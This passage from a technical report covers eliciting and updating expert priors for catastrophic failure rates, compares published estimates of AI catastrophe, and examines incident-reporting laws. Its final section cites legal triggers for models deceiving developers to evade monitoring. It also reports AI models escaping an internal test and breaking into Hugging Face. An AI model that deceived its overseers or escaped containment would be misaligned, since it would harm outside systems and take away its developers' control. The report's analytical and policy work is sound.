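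A better method is to ask experts directly for b, the failure-free period that would halve their expected failure rate. Asking how far one failure next year would raise that rate then gives a. The two answers may be inconsistent. For example, if an expert's mean is one in 10,000 a year and 1,000 failure-free years would halve it, then b is 1,000 and a is 0.1, so one early failure should multiply the mean by 11. If the expert says the mean would only double, no gamma distribution with that mean matches both answers, and the analyst needs to use a different distribution or discuss the answers further with the expert.

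The choice of shape affects updating more than it affects the prior itself. Lin and Johnson (2016), in *Discrepancy in the Results Generated from Bayesian Update of Lognormal Distributions*, updated a lognormal prior and a gamma prior that had the same mean, one failure in 100,000 hours, and the same variance:

| Record | Updated mean per hour, lognormal | Updated mean per hour, gamma |
|---|---|---|
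| No failure in 10,000 hours | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| No failure in 100,000 hours | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| No failure in 1 million hours | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One failure in 10,000 hours | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

After a million hours without an event, the gamma prior gives a posterior mean less than a fifth of the lognormal's. Lin and Johnson attribute such gaps to errors in the calculation and in the conversion between distributions. Much of this gap, however, comes from a real difference between the priors, since the matching gamma has a = 0.16 and so has far more of its probability close to zero. Analysts often convert lognormals to gammas for convenience, as Eide and colleagues did, but when a technology has gone a long time without an event, the conversion makes it look safer.

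### Counting the same evidence twice

Eide and colleagues had 20 years of records but used only the last four for the update. The panel had given its judgements between 2003 and February 2004, so its members already knew what had happened up to about the end of 2003. Adding all 1,179 reactor-years would have given a mean of

0.382 / (195.2 + 1,179.0) = 2.8 × 10⁻⁴

which is a third of the correct figure. About 927 reactor-years would have counted twice, once in the experts' judgement and once in the formula. The result would even have been lower than 4.2 × 10⁻⁴, the estimate that the Jeffreys prior gives from the whole record with no experts at all.

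Updating the prior with the old record would also have overridden the panel's deliberate choice of a small-break frequency above the historical rate, because it would have treated those years as new evidence that the experts were wrong. Eide and colleagues took the panel's concern about corrosion cracking seriously and suggested that the original prior might still suit plants especially prone to it.

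They were less consistent about when to update. For boiling-water reactors, which also had no small breaks from 1988 to 2007, they kept the elicited frequency because the estimate from the record alone was higher. They reasoned that a record with no breaks might overstate the rate. But new exposure should count whichever way it moves the estimate, because an analyst who can choose when to update can also choose the result. In this case the effect would have been small. At the average rate of operation, the four new years would have lowered the boiling-water mean by roughly a tenth.

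The simplest way to avoid counting evidence twice is to set a cut-off date for the evidence dossier and treat everything after it as new data. Asking experts to ignore a record they already know is a poor substitute. The analyst should also check for less obvious overlaps. A panellist may have based a starting estimate on the same operating record, or an industry-wide prior may already include data from the plant it will be applied to.

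### When an event contradicts the prior

The gamma formula gives an answer for any data, including data that the prior made almost impossible. Statisticians call this prior-data conflict. To look for it, the analyst calculates how probable the observed record was before anyone saw it. Averaging the Poisson probability of no failures over a gamma prior gives

P(no failures in T) = (b / (b + T))^a

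Under the small-break prior, the probability of no break in 252.1 reactor-years is 73% and the probability of at least one is 27%, so neither result would have been a reason to doubt the panel. Under the large-break prior, the probability of at least one break in the same period is 0.07%, or about one in 1,500. If a large pipe had broken in 2005, simply updating to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ would have been inadequate, because such an improbable event would have been a reason to doubt the panel's prior.

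A record with no failures seldom conflicts with a wide prior. Even 10,000 reactor-years without a small break would have had a 22% chance under the small-break prior. Narrower priors can conflict with records that show fewer failures than expected, as well as those that show more. Lin and Johnson want risk software to warn users of such conflicts, which the two programs they examined did not do adequately. Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, who compiled a later set of American reactor priors, also advise checking that a prior is consistent with a plant's own data before combining them, according to *Appendix B Generic Failure Data*.

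No established threshold separates a surprising result from one that contradicts the prior, so the analyst should choose one beforehand, perhaps 1%. Any catastrophic failure is improbable under a low prior, even a correct one, so the test cannot show whether the failure was bad luck or the experts misjudged the risk. To judge that, the analyst needs to compare the prior with an alternative.

An analyst can reserve a little probability, before any data arrive, for the possibility that the panel has missed something. For example, the analyst could give a 1% chance to a large-break rate of one in 1,000 per reactor-year and 99% to the elicited prior. One break in 252.1 reactor-years then raises the probability of the higher rate from 1% to 74%, because the break is nearly 300 times as probable at that rate as under the elicited prior. The mean becomes 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, some 60 times the result of updating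 the elicited prior alone. The drawback is that the mean before any break also rises, from 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. The 1% and the one in 1,000 are also elicited judgements that someone has to defend.

The sets of gamma priors that Troffaes and colleagues use can also reveal a conflict between the prior and the data, provided that b has a range as well as the mean. Suppose the prior means run from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ a year and one failure occurs in 100 years. If b is fixed at 1,000 years, the updated means run from 9 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, which looks like near-perfect agreement. If b can be anything from 1,000 to 10,000 years, they run from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, use this widening as a warning sign. When an underwater robot's observations fall outside the expected range, the bounds on its estimates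 move apart. If this happens to many estimates at once, the robot may be in muddy water that it has not detected.

### When to elicit again

Updating assumes that the question, the system and the experts' understanding of how the system fails have stayed the same, but a catastrophic failure often changes at least one of them.

The investigation may trace the failure to a cause that the panel deliberately excluded. The pipe-break panel excluded earthquakes, so a break caused by an earthquake would leave k at zero for the frequency it estimated. The prior would still hold, but the total risk would need a new estimate for earthquakes. If the failure instead came from an ageing mechanism that nobody had thought of, it would count as an event and also undermine the reasoning behind the prior, so a new elicitation would be better than adding 1 to a.

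The makers may also change the design after a catastrophic failure. Zhao, Robu and colleagues point out that engineers normally do this with robots, which makes the failure data obsolete. The updated distribution then describes the old design. The failure is still evidence about the new version, but how much depends on whether the repair worked, which experts would have to judge.

A new panel will know about the failure, so its prior already takes the event into account. Updating that prior on the event would count it twice, so the analyst should count exposure only from the new cut-off date. Publishing the old prior and its mechanical update beside the new prior would let readers separate the effect of the failure itself from the effect of the experts' interpretation of it.

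### Using only the beliefs the experts can defend

Experts can sometimes defend one or two statements about a failure rate but not a whole distribution. An engineer may be 90% confident that a design flaw is absent but unable to say anything useful about the failure rate if it is present. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only such partial beliefs and finds the least favourable posterior that any prior consistent with them could produce. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that this method belongs to robust Bayesian analysis, which studies how much the conclusions change when the inputs do.

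The simplest case needs one number: θ, the probability that the catastrophic failure is impossible. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, may lie on any rates at all. Zhao, Robu and colleagues cite a proof by Strigini and Povyakalo that the prior with the highest posterior mean concentrates all of it on a single rate, q. They work with a probability per trial, but the argument is the same for a rate. After exposure T with no failure, the mean is

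(1 − θ) × q × e^(−qT) / (θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−qT))

Dropping the second term in the denominator can only make this larger. The product q × e^(−qT) is greatest when q = 1/T, where it equals 1/(2.718 × T). Therefore

mean rate < (1 − θ) / (θ × 2.718 × T)

For the hypothetical technology with 20 years of operation and no failures, 90% confidence that the failure is impossible limits the mean to 0.002 a year, and 50% confidence limits it to 0.018. With 90% confidence, it would take 41,000 years without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million. That is still far too long, though much shorter than the 500,000 years required with the Jeffreys prior.

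Regulators may prefer to know how confident they can be that the rate is below some limit p. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove a theorem for this case. The assessor has a probability θ that the rate is no higher than an engineering target ε, which is below p. With no failures, the worst prior has just two points. It places θ exactly at ε, the highest rate the belief allows, and the rest just above p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to expose. The exposure needed to reach confidence c is then approximately

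T = ln[ c/(1 − c) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε)

This formula produced the 69 million and 476 million miles in the earlier example of self-driving cars, with θ at 90% and 10%.

The theorem extends to software updates. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from the start. This is because the assessor's belief about the target applied only to the old version, and 80% confidence that the new version is no worse is a weak substitute for that belief.

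An analyst has to find the worst prior separately for each question, because the prior that gives the highest mean does not give the lowest confidence in a limit. Zhao, Salako and colleagues show that using one in place of the other makes the answer too optimistic.

### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic to use

No expert holds these worst-case priors. In the first bound, the bad rate is 1/T, so it falls as the record grows, from 1/20 per year after 20 years to 1/100 per year after 100. In the second, no amount of event-free driving can support a limit below ε, because the experts stated no belief about rates lower than that.

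A failure raises the required mileage further. Zhao and colleagues calculated the miles needed to claim, with 95% confidence, a death rate below 4.12 per billion miles after one death. The Jeffreys prior requires 948 million miles, and the conservative method with θ = 90% requires 3.9 billion. The worst prior now puts the 90% probability on the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, which they set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, so a death is almost impossible for a good car. Setting this floor a thousand times lower would add about 1.7 billion miles, and with no floor, no distance would be enough. A regulator would have trouble defending a decision that depends on whether the floor is 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹⁸.

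Zhao and colleagues reply that the method is not always pessimistic, since 69 million miles is a quarter of the classical requirement. They add that a disappointing result is useful because it shows a gap between the evidence and the claim. This is a fair defence of the method as a check, but a less convincing reason to base a licence on the worst case alone, because a limit that rejects every new technology doesn't help anyone choose between them.

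The conservative results also become less pessimistic as experts specify more of their beliefs. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), they approach the ordinary Bayesian results as the partial beliefs approach a complete prior. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues give a theorem for experts who assign probabilities to several ranges of rates, as they do in the roulette method. With no failures, the highest possible mean comes from putting each range's probability at a single point in that range, with the points chosen to maximize the mean.

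For the expert who placed 20 chips between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³, the theorem implies that after 20 years without an event, the mean rate is at most about one in 15,000 a year. This is only about 2.5 times the one in 37,000 obtained by assuming the chips were spread evenly within their bins. But the limit holds only if the expert ruled out rates above 10⁻³. If the top chip means "anything above 10⁻⁴", the limit rises to about one in 1,000.

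## What has been elicited about AI catastrophe so far

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to 21.5%. Some of that gap is real disagreement, but much of it arises because the organisers asked about different events, asked different kinds of people and combined the answers in different ways.

### The MIT Delphi study

The 21.5% comes from a Delphi study run from MIT. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible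 to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Between rounds they saw histograms of the answers and one another's anonymous comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy. The experts answered once for a world that takes no new precautions and once for a world that takes "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones:

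| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophe, no new precautions | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Assuming no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a mean probability of at least 10%. Nobody asked them for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and the separate figures do not determine it. That probability would be above 90% if the 24 risks were independent, but could be as low as 21.5% if they were different routes to the same event.

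The method has two strengths. Experts spread points over levels of harm, which gives a distribution instead of a single number, much as the roulette method does, and they explained their answers. But the top level runs from a million deaths to extinction, so the results don't show how the experts divided their probability within that range. The published 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the average might shift with a different sample of experts, not a range for the risk itself.

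The event is also too loosely defined for a prior. One severity level covers ten kinds of harm, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for these harms may not be equivalent and that experts may have pictured different routes to them. A loss of $50 billion fits no level, because "severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. This gap appeared when the organisers raised the upper threshold, after pilot testing showed that some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

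The choice of experts could have raised the figures. Some volunteered through a public form, and 163 of the 826 people whom the organisers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists may be less well calibrated than forecasters with a track record. They describe their figures as a summary of belief, not calibrated frequencies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary of the study, states its main finding without this caution, saying that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe.

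### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now surveys a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and researchers at policy institutes.

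The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a round from May and June 2026 that asked about two sizes of disaster. The smaller is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If it does happen, the experts and superforecasters put the chance that it happens by 2031 at 25% and by 2035 at 50%. Multiplying the experts' 62% by 25% gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

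The larger disaster is one in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The institute asked about it under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

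| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These events are much better defined than MIT's. The institute also carefully defined a question about when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as an early "yes" because the models were already out and the question covered only initial release. Few questions about catastrophe have had their wording tested by a real event in this way.

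The published answers are medians, however, which hide how far the experts disagree. A prior needs to reflect both that disagreement and each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each accounted for about half of the variation across all the forecasts in the panel's earlier rounds.

The institute's 2022 tournament used the same threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.01% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2.1% chance by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 0.35% and 12%. For human extinction from AI by 2100, which the tournament defined as a population below 5,000, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters and about 3% among experts. The superforecasters were far less worried than the experts about these largest disasters, but in 2026 they were slightly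 more worried about the smaller one.

### Why the numbers cannot simply be averaged

| Exercise | Event | Date | Estimate | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Delphi | 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or vast intangible harm, from dangerous capabilities alone | 2030 | 21.5% | Mean |
| LEAP, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% | Median |
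| LEAP, 2026 | A tenth of humanity dies | 2100 | Experts 2% (slow) or 10% (rapid) | Median |
| Tournament, 2022 | A tenth of humanity dies | 2100 | Superforecasters 2.1%, experts 12% | Median |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, experts 3% | Median |

MIT and the Forecasting Research Institute both used a threshold of $100 billion, but MIT paired it with a million deaths and the institute paired it with 50 deaths. Almost any MIT catastrophe that involves deaths or money would therefore also count as the institute's smaller event. Yet the MIT panel gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from one of 24 risks, while LEAP's experts gave about a 16% chance of reaching the easier threshold by 2031 from all causes. Either the MIT experts were more worried or they were thinking of something else, such as intangible harm or losses that build up gradually. According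 to the Forecasting Research Institute, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. At that rate, losses would exceed $100 billion in five years, so an expert who added them up and attributed most of them to AI could predict a "catastrophe" without expecting any single disaster.

To turn the chance of a million deaths into the chance of 800 million, roughly a tenth of humanity, an analyst needs to know how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. Suppose the chance of exceeding a death toll is inversely proportional to the toll raised to some power. If the power is 1, the larger disaster is 800 times less likely than the smaller, and 21.5% becomes 0.03%. If the power is one half, it is 28 times less likely, and 21.5% becomes 0.8%. Nobody has elicited the power, and this calculation also wrongly treats the whole 21.5% as a chance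 of deaths. Saeri and colleagues say their results broadly agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but acknowledge that differences in definition make comparison with the tournament difficult. The conversion is so uncertain that almost any two figures could be made to agree. Estimating the chance of extinction this way is harder still, since extinction may have causes that smaller disasters do not share.

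Different horizons need converting to yearly rates. If P is the probability of a catastrophe within T years and the rate is constant, the rate is

λ = −ln(1 − P) / T

MIT's 21.5% over five years is equivalent to a constant rate of 4.8% a year. The medians for LEAP's rapid scenario imply about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards, so a constant rate does not fit them. All these forecasts are per calendar year, so an analyst who wants a rate per agent-hour would also need a forecast of how much people will use AI agents.

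Combining the estimates for LEAP's two scenarios requires a probability for each scenario. Ignoring anything in between, a 25% chance of rapid progress gives a combined estimate of 4% by 2100, and a 75% chance gives 8%. An earlier LEAP question about the scenarios asked forecasters to predict how others would later judge AI progress, not how likely each scenario was. After readers pointed out the error this had caused, the Forecasting Research Institute revised the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

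Lastly, MIT reported means while the institute reported medians, and the two can differ widely for AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey of 1,321 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% and whose mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Anyone merging the exercises should start from the individual answers, which Saeri and colleagues published for the MIT study, and should elicit the missing conversions from a new panel.

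### SaferAI's risk models

The French nonprofit SaferAI takes a different approach. It splits the risk into parts, as the pipe-break panel did, and asks experts how AI would change each part. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their categories for cybercrime allow 560 combinations, from which they picked nine.
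2. Break each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate the factors for a world without useful AI, from past attacks and published statistics.
4. Choose an indicator of AI capability for each factor, usually a benchmark.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if AI reached a given score on that benchmark.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

The expected yearly damage in a scenario is

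damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose that 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, that 5% succeed, and that each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups, the attempts and the success rate by half each, the damage more than triples, to $169 million. (These numbers are invented.)

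The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of several steps, such as getting into the network and then moving through it. Experts judge each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. This avoids the worst mistake with dependent safeguards, which is to treat them as independent. Murray and colleagues' model leaves out other dependencies. For example, they note that an attack that works more often would probably attract more attackers, but the model does not link the success rate to the number of attackers.

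The design conditions the experts' estimates on benchmark scores. A typical question is how likely a criminal group is to succeed at a step if its AI can solve a certain hacking task and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. When a new model comes out, the analyst can look up its score and find the matching risk estimate without consulting the experts again. This works only while the benchmark still has unsolved tasks. It also assumes that performance on hacking puzzles predicts skills they do not test, such as tricking employees.

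Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried the method on nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, recruited nine, and ran an IDEA panel with superforecasters leading the discussion. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability, giving IDEA's usual four answers, with reasons, for each of the 50 estimates. Over two rounds, this came to as many as 400 numbers per expert.

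To combine the experts' estimates, the simulation repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. The result is an equally weighted linear pool.

The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and more so as the hypothetical AI became more capable. An expert who knows that their estimate is far from the group's might be expected to give a wider range. Some experts did this and others hardly did, with correlations between the width of an expert's ranges and the distance from the group's average varying from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of capability. A facilitator sitting with each expert, as in the pipe-break study, could have asked both experts about their answers.

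Because human panels were slow, language models playing five security experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. The results suggested that the best AI of October 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with no single factor driving the increase. Expected damage fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, but Murray and colleagues think part of this fall is an artefact. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the skewed estimates for a world without AI, which can greatly lower the mean. On a lognormal curve, cutting the 95th percentile from ten times the median to three times the median roughly halves the mean without changing the median.

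Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also say that their method probably underestimates risks with fat tails, and they recommend modeling those risks separately. SaferAI's results are therefore about costly crime, not catastrophe. A panel on catastrophe could borrow the method's structure if it can list the steps and find evidence for them.

### Language models as panellists

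If language models could replace human panellists, they would remove the burden of 400 numbers. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested this replacement with panels of five simulated experts. Each expert gave an estimate with reasons, another model summarised the answers anonymously, and the experts then revised their estimates.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the simulated experts on quantities with known answers. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one result at a time, and asked the panel to predict it from the others. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and true success rates was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. But the true value fell within the panellists' plausible ranges in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.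 Like human experts, the simulated ones seem to have been better at best guesses than at ranges.

The panellists' accuracy depended on knowing which AI systems the results belonged to. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and the benchmarks, the correlation turned negative on two of the three benchmarks. This is partly reassuring, since estimates should get worse when evidence is removed. But it also shows how much the panel was helped by known results for similar systems, among which it was filling a gap. On one benchmark, its largest deviation came when the system it had to estimate was better than every system it had seen.

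They also compared simulated panels with human ones. In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels had estimated how likely criminals were to develop malware with AI help, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The panel simulated with GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one of them. In the ransomware study, the simulated panels were close to the humans on probabilities but not on counts such as the number of attackers. In an elicitation on melting ice sheets, the simulated medians for sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming were 65 millimetres, about half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two language models differed by a factor of 2.6.

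One disagreement came from an ambiguous question. The ransomware briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was about the amount a paying victim gives, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures. Reading their reasons exposed the ambiguity, and rewording the question brought GPT-5.1's estimate within 6% of the human median. A cheap simulated panel could be very useful for testing questions before human experts answer them, even if nobody trusts its final numbers.

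Lorenz and Fritz say that none of this can prove that an estimate of an unobservable quantity is right. They treat accuracy on known quantities as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable estimator. The same problem arises when human experts are tested on seed questions, but it is larger here. A benchmark score is a percentage that can be compared with about 20 similar ones, whereas a catastrophe that has never happened has no close comparisons. The panels also diverged most from humans, and from each other, when they had to extrapolate.

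Simulated experts are also too much alike. In the ransomware study, five personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points before the discussion and by only 0.5 afterwards. The narrowing comes more from the shared model than from shared evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports a mean answer of 10.2% across models, with the middle 90% of answers running from 3.5% to 15.8%. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much. A prior built from such a panel would look precise but leave out most of the disagreement that matters.

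### Missing seeds and scores

| Standard | MIT Delphi | LEAP | SaferAI's ransomware panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined event | Loosely | Yes | Yes, but not a catastrophe |
| Training | Written definitions and guidance | Superforecasters have long practice | Forecasting advice and calibration exercises |
| Seed questions | None reported | Near-term questions could serve | None reported |
| Weights | Equal | None (medians) | Equal |
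| Distribution | Five levels of harm | One probability per date | A range for every factor |
| Recorded reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No published study of AI risk appears to weight its experts by Cooke's scores. The closest is Scalable Delphi's repeat of the ice-sheet elicitation, which used Cooke's equal-weight pool. Nobody therefore knows whether the specialists behind the 21.5% or the 10% figure give reliable ranges, and the record of experts on other subjects suggests that most do not.

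Adding seeds would not be hard. LEAP's experts have already forecast how much Americans will report to the FBI that they lost to cyber-enabled crime in 2026. The median forecasts were $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The same question without the scenarios would make a good prediction seed.

### Belief and Plausibility instead of one probability

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that asking for a probability of AI catastrophe is itself a problem. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), named after the popular term for the probability of an AI apocalypse, he argues that most uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance, not chance, and that a single number mixes the two.

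In his example, you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the "Belief" that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones will give a probability of 1/3. All three answers are sensible, and the gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures your ignorance of the hidden sides.

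For AI, an expert would divide a total of 1 between confidence that a catastrophe will happen (C), confidence that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the implied probability is C/(C + N). Lohn applies this to a study in which sceptics put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.1% and concerned experts put it at 25%. The sceptics' C, N and I might be 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5, and the concerned group's 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. Both groups would then see the same tiny amount of evidence for catastrophe, but disagree about how much evidence there is against it and how much is unknown. Lohn does not claim that the groups thought this, since nobody asked them, but the example shows that a single probability can hide the source of a disagreement.

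The arithmetic for combining experts is less appealing. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe and combines them as independent sources of evidence:

| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 1 |
| Confidence that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Confidence that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

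The Belief varies tenfold depending on what the remainder means and which rule is used. Lohn admits that the rules can produce strange results and that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have less practice with them. He recommends the approach for thinking and communicating more clearly, not for accuracy.

SaferAI's method paper, which predates Lohn's brief, contains the main argument on the other side. American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A regulator cannot enforce such a limit, or compare AI with other dangers, without numbers. A prediction of a tenfold rise in damage is also much easier to prove wrong than a prediction of a "significant" rise. This argument is strong against purely verbal assessments but weaker against Lohn, whose measures are also numbers.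 If the limit were 10%, a risk with a Belief of 20% would fail and one with a Plausibility of 5% would pass. But the regulator would still need a rule for a risk with a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%, and most AI risks would probably be in that position.

Lohn's criticism applies best to the single probabilities that forecasters usually give. A prior for a rate can express a lot of ignorance, since it also determines how far new evidence would move the estimate. Lohn objects that distributions impose a shape that the evidence rarely justifies, which is true of the gamma and lognormal curves that analysts fit. A panel can partly address this objection by asking each expert how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe and recording the answers beside the percentiles, while still using the percentiles to form the prior.

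## What sparse AI incident reports do to an elicited prior

A panel that elicits a prior for AI catastrophe today will have little data to update it with. Governments have begun to require incident reports from AI developers, but the rules cover few events, the reports are confidential, and nobody knows how many events go unreported. The gamma update still works, but the analyst has to discount the exposure for missing reports. Lesser incidents can provide some of the missing evidence, but using them requires another elicited number.

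### What a regulator would receive

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident that they must report:

1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that define it), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
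2. A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

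Only the fourth trigger can capture an event that did no harm. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four triggers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares both laws with a similar one in Illinois. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and its voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds deadlines.

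| Rule | Triggers | Deadline | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four above | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same four | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
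| EU code of practice | Disrupted infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, other serious harm | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively | Confidential |

California's rules produced no report in their first real test. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, and that none of the incidents triggered the law. A state emergency official told a hearing in August that the OpenAI intrusion "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The public learned of it from OpenAI and outside investigators. The EU's trigger for cybersecurity breaches seems closer to covering such a case, though it is less clear whether it applies to a model still in internal testing.

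No totals of incident reports have been published yet. California's official register entry, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027 and shows none filed. New York's law takes effect the same day, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley.

The totals will be hard to use when they arrive. California's summary will cover incidents that officials have reviewed since the previous summary, whenever the incidents happened. A developer may report the same incident to both states, and outsiders can't identify duplicates from anonymised totals. California may also let developers follow an equivalent federal rule without sending the state a copy, whereas New York requires one. Neither state's form includes a question about how much the model was used, so a regulator would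 have a count of failures but no measure of exposure to divide it by.

The definitions may also change. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November that include wider incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, also says California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. A wider definition would raise the count even if AI failed no more often, so the analyst should start a new record on the day the rule changes.

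### Discounting the exposure

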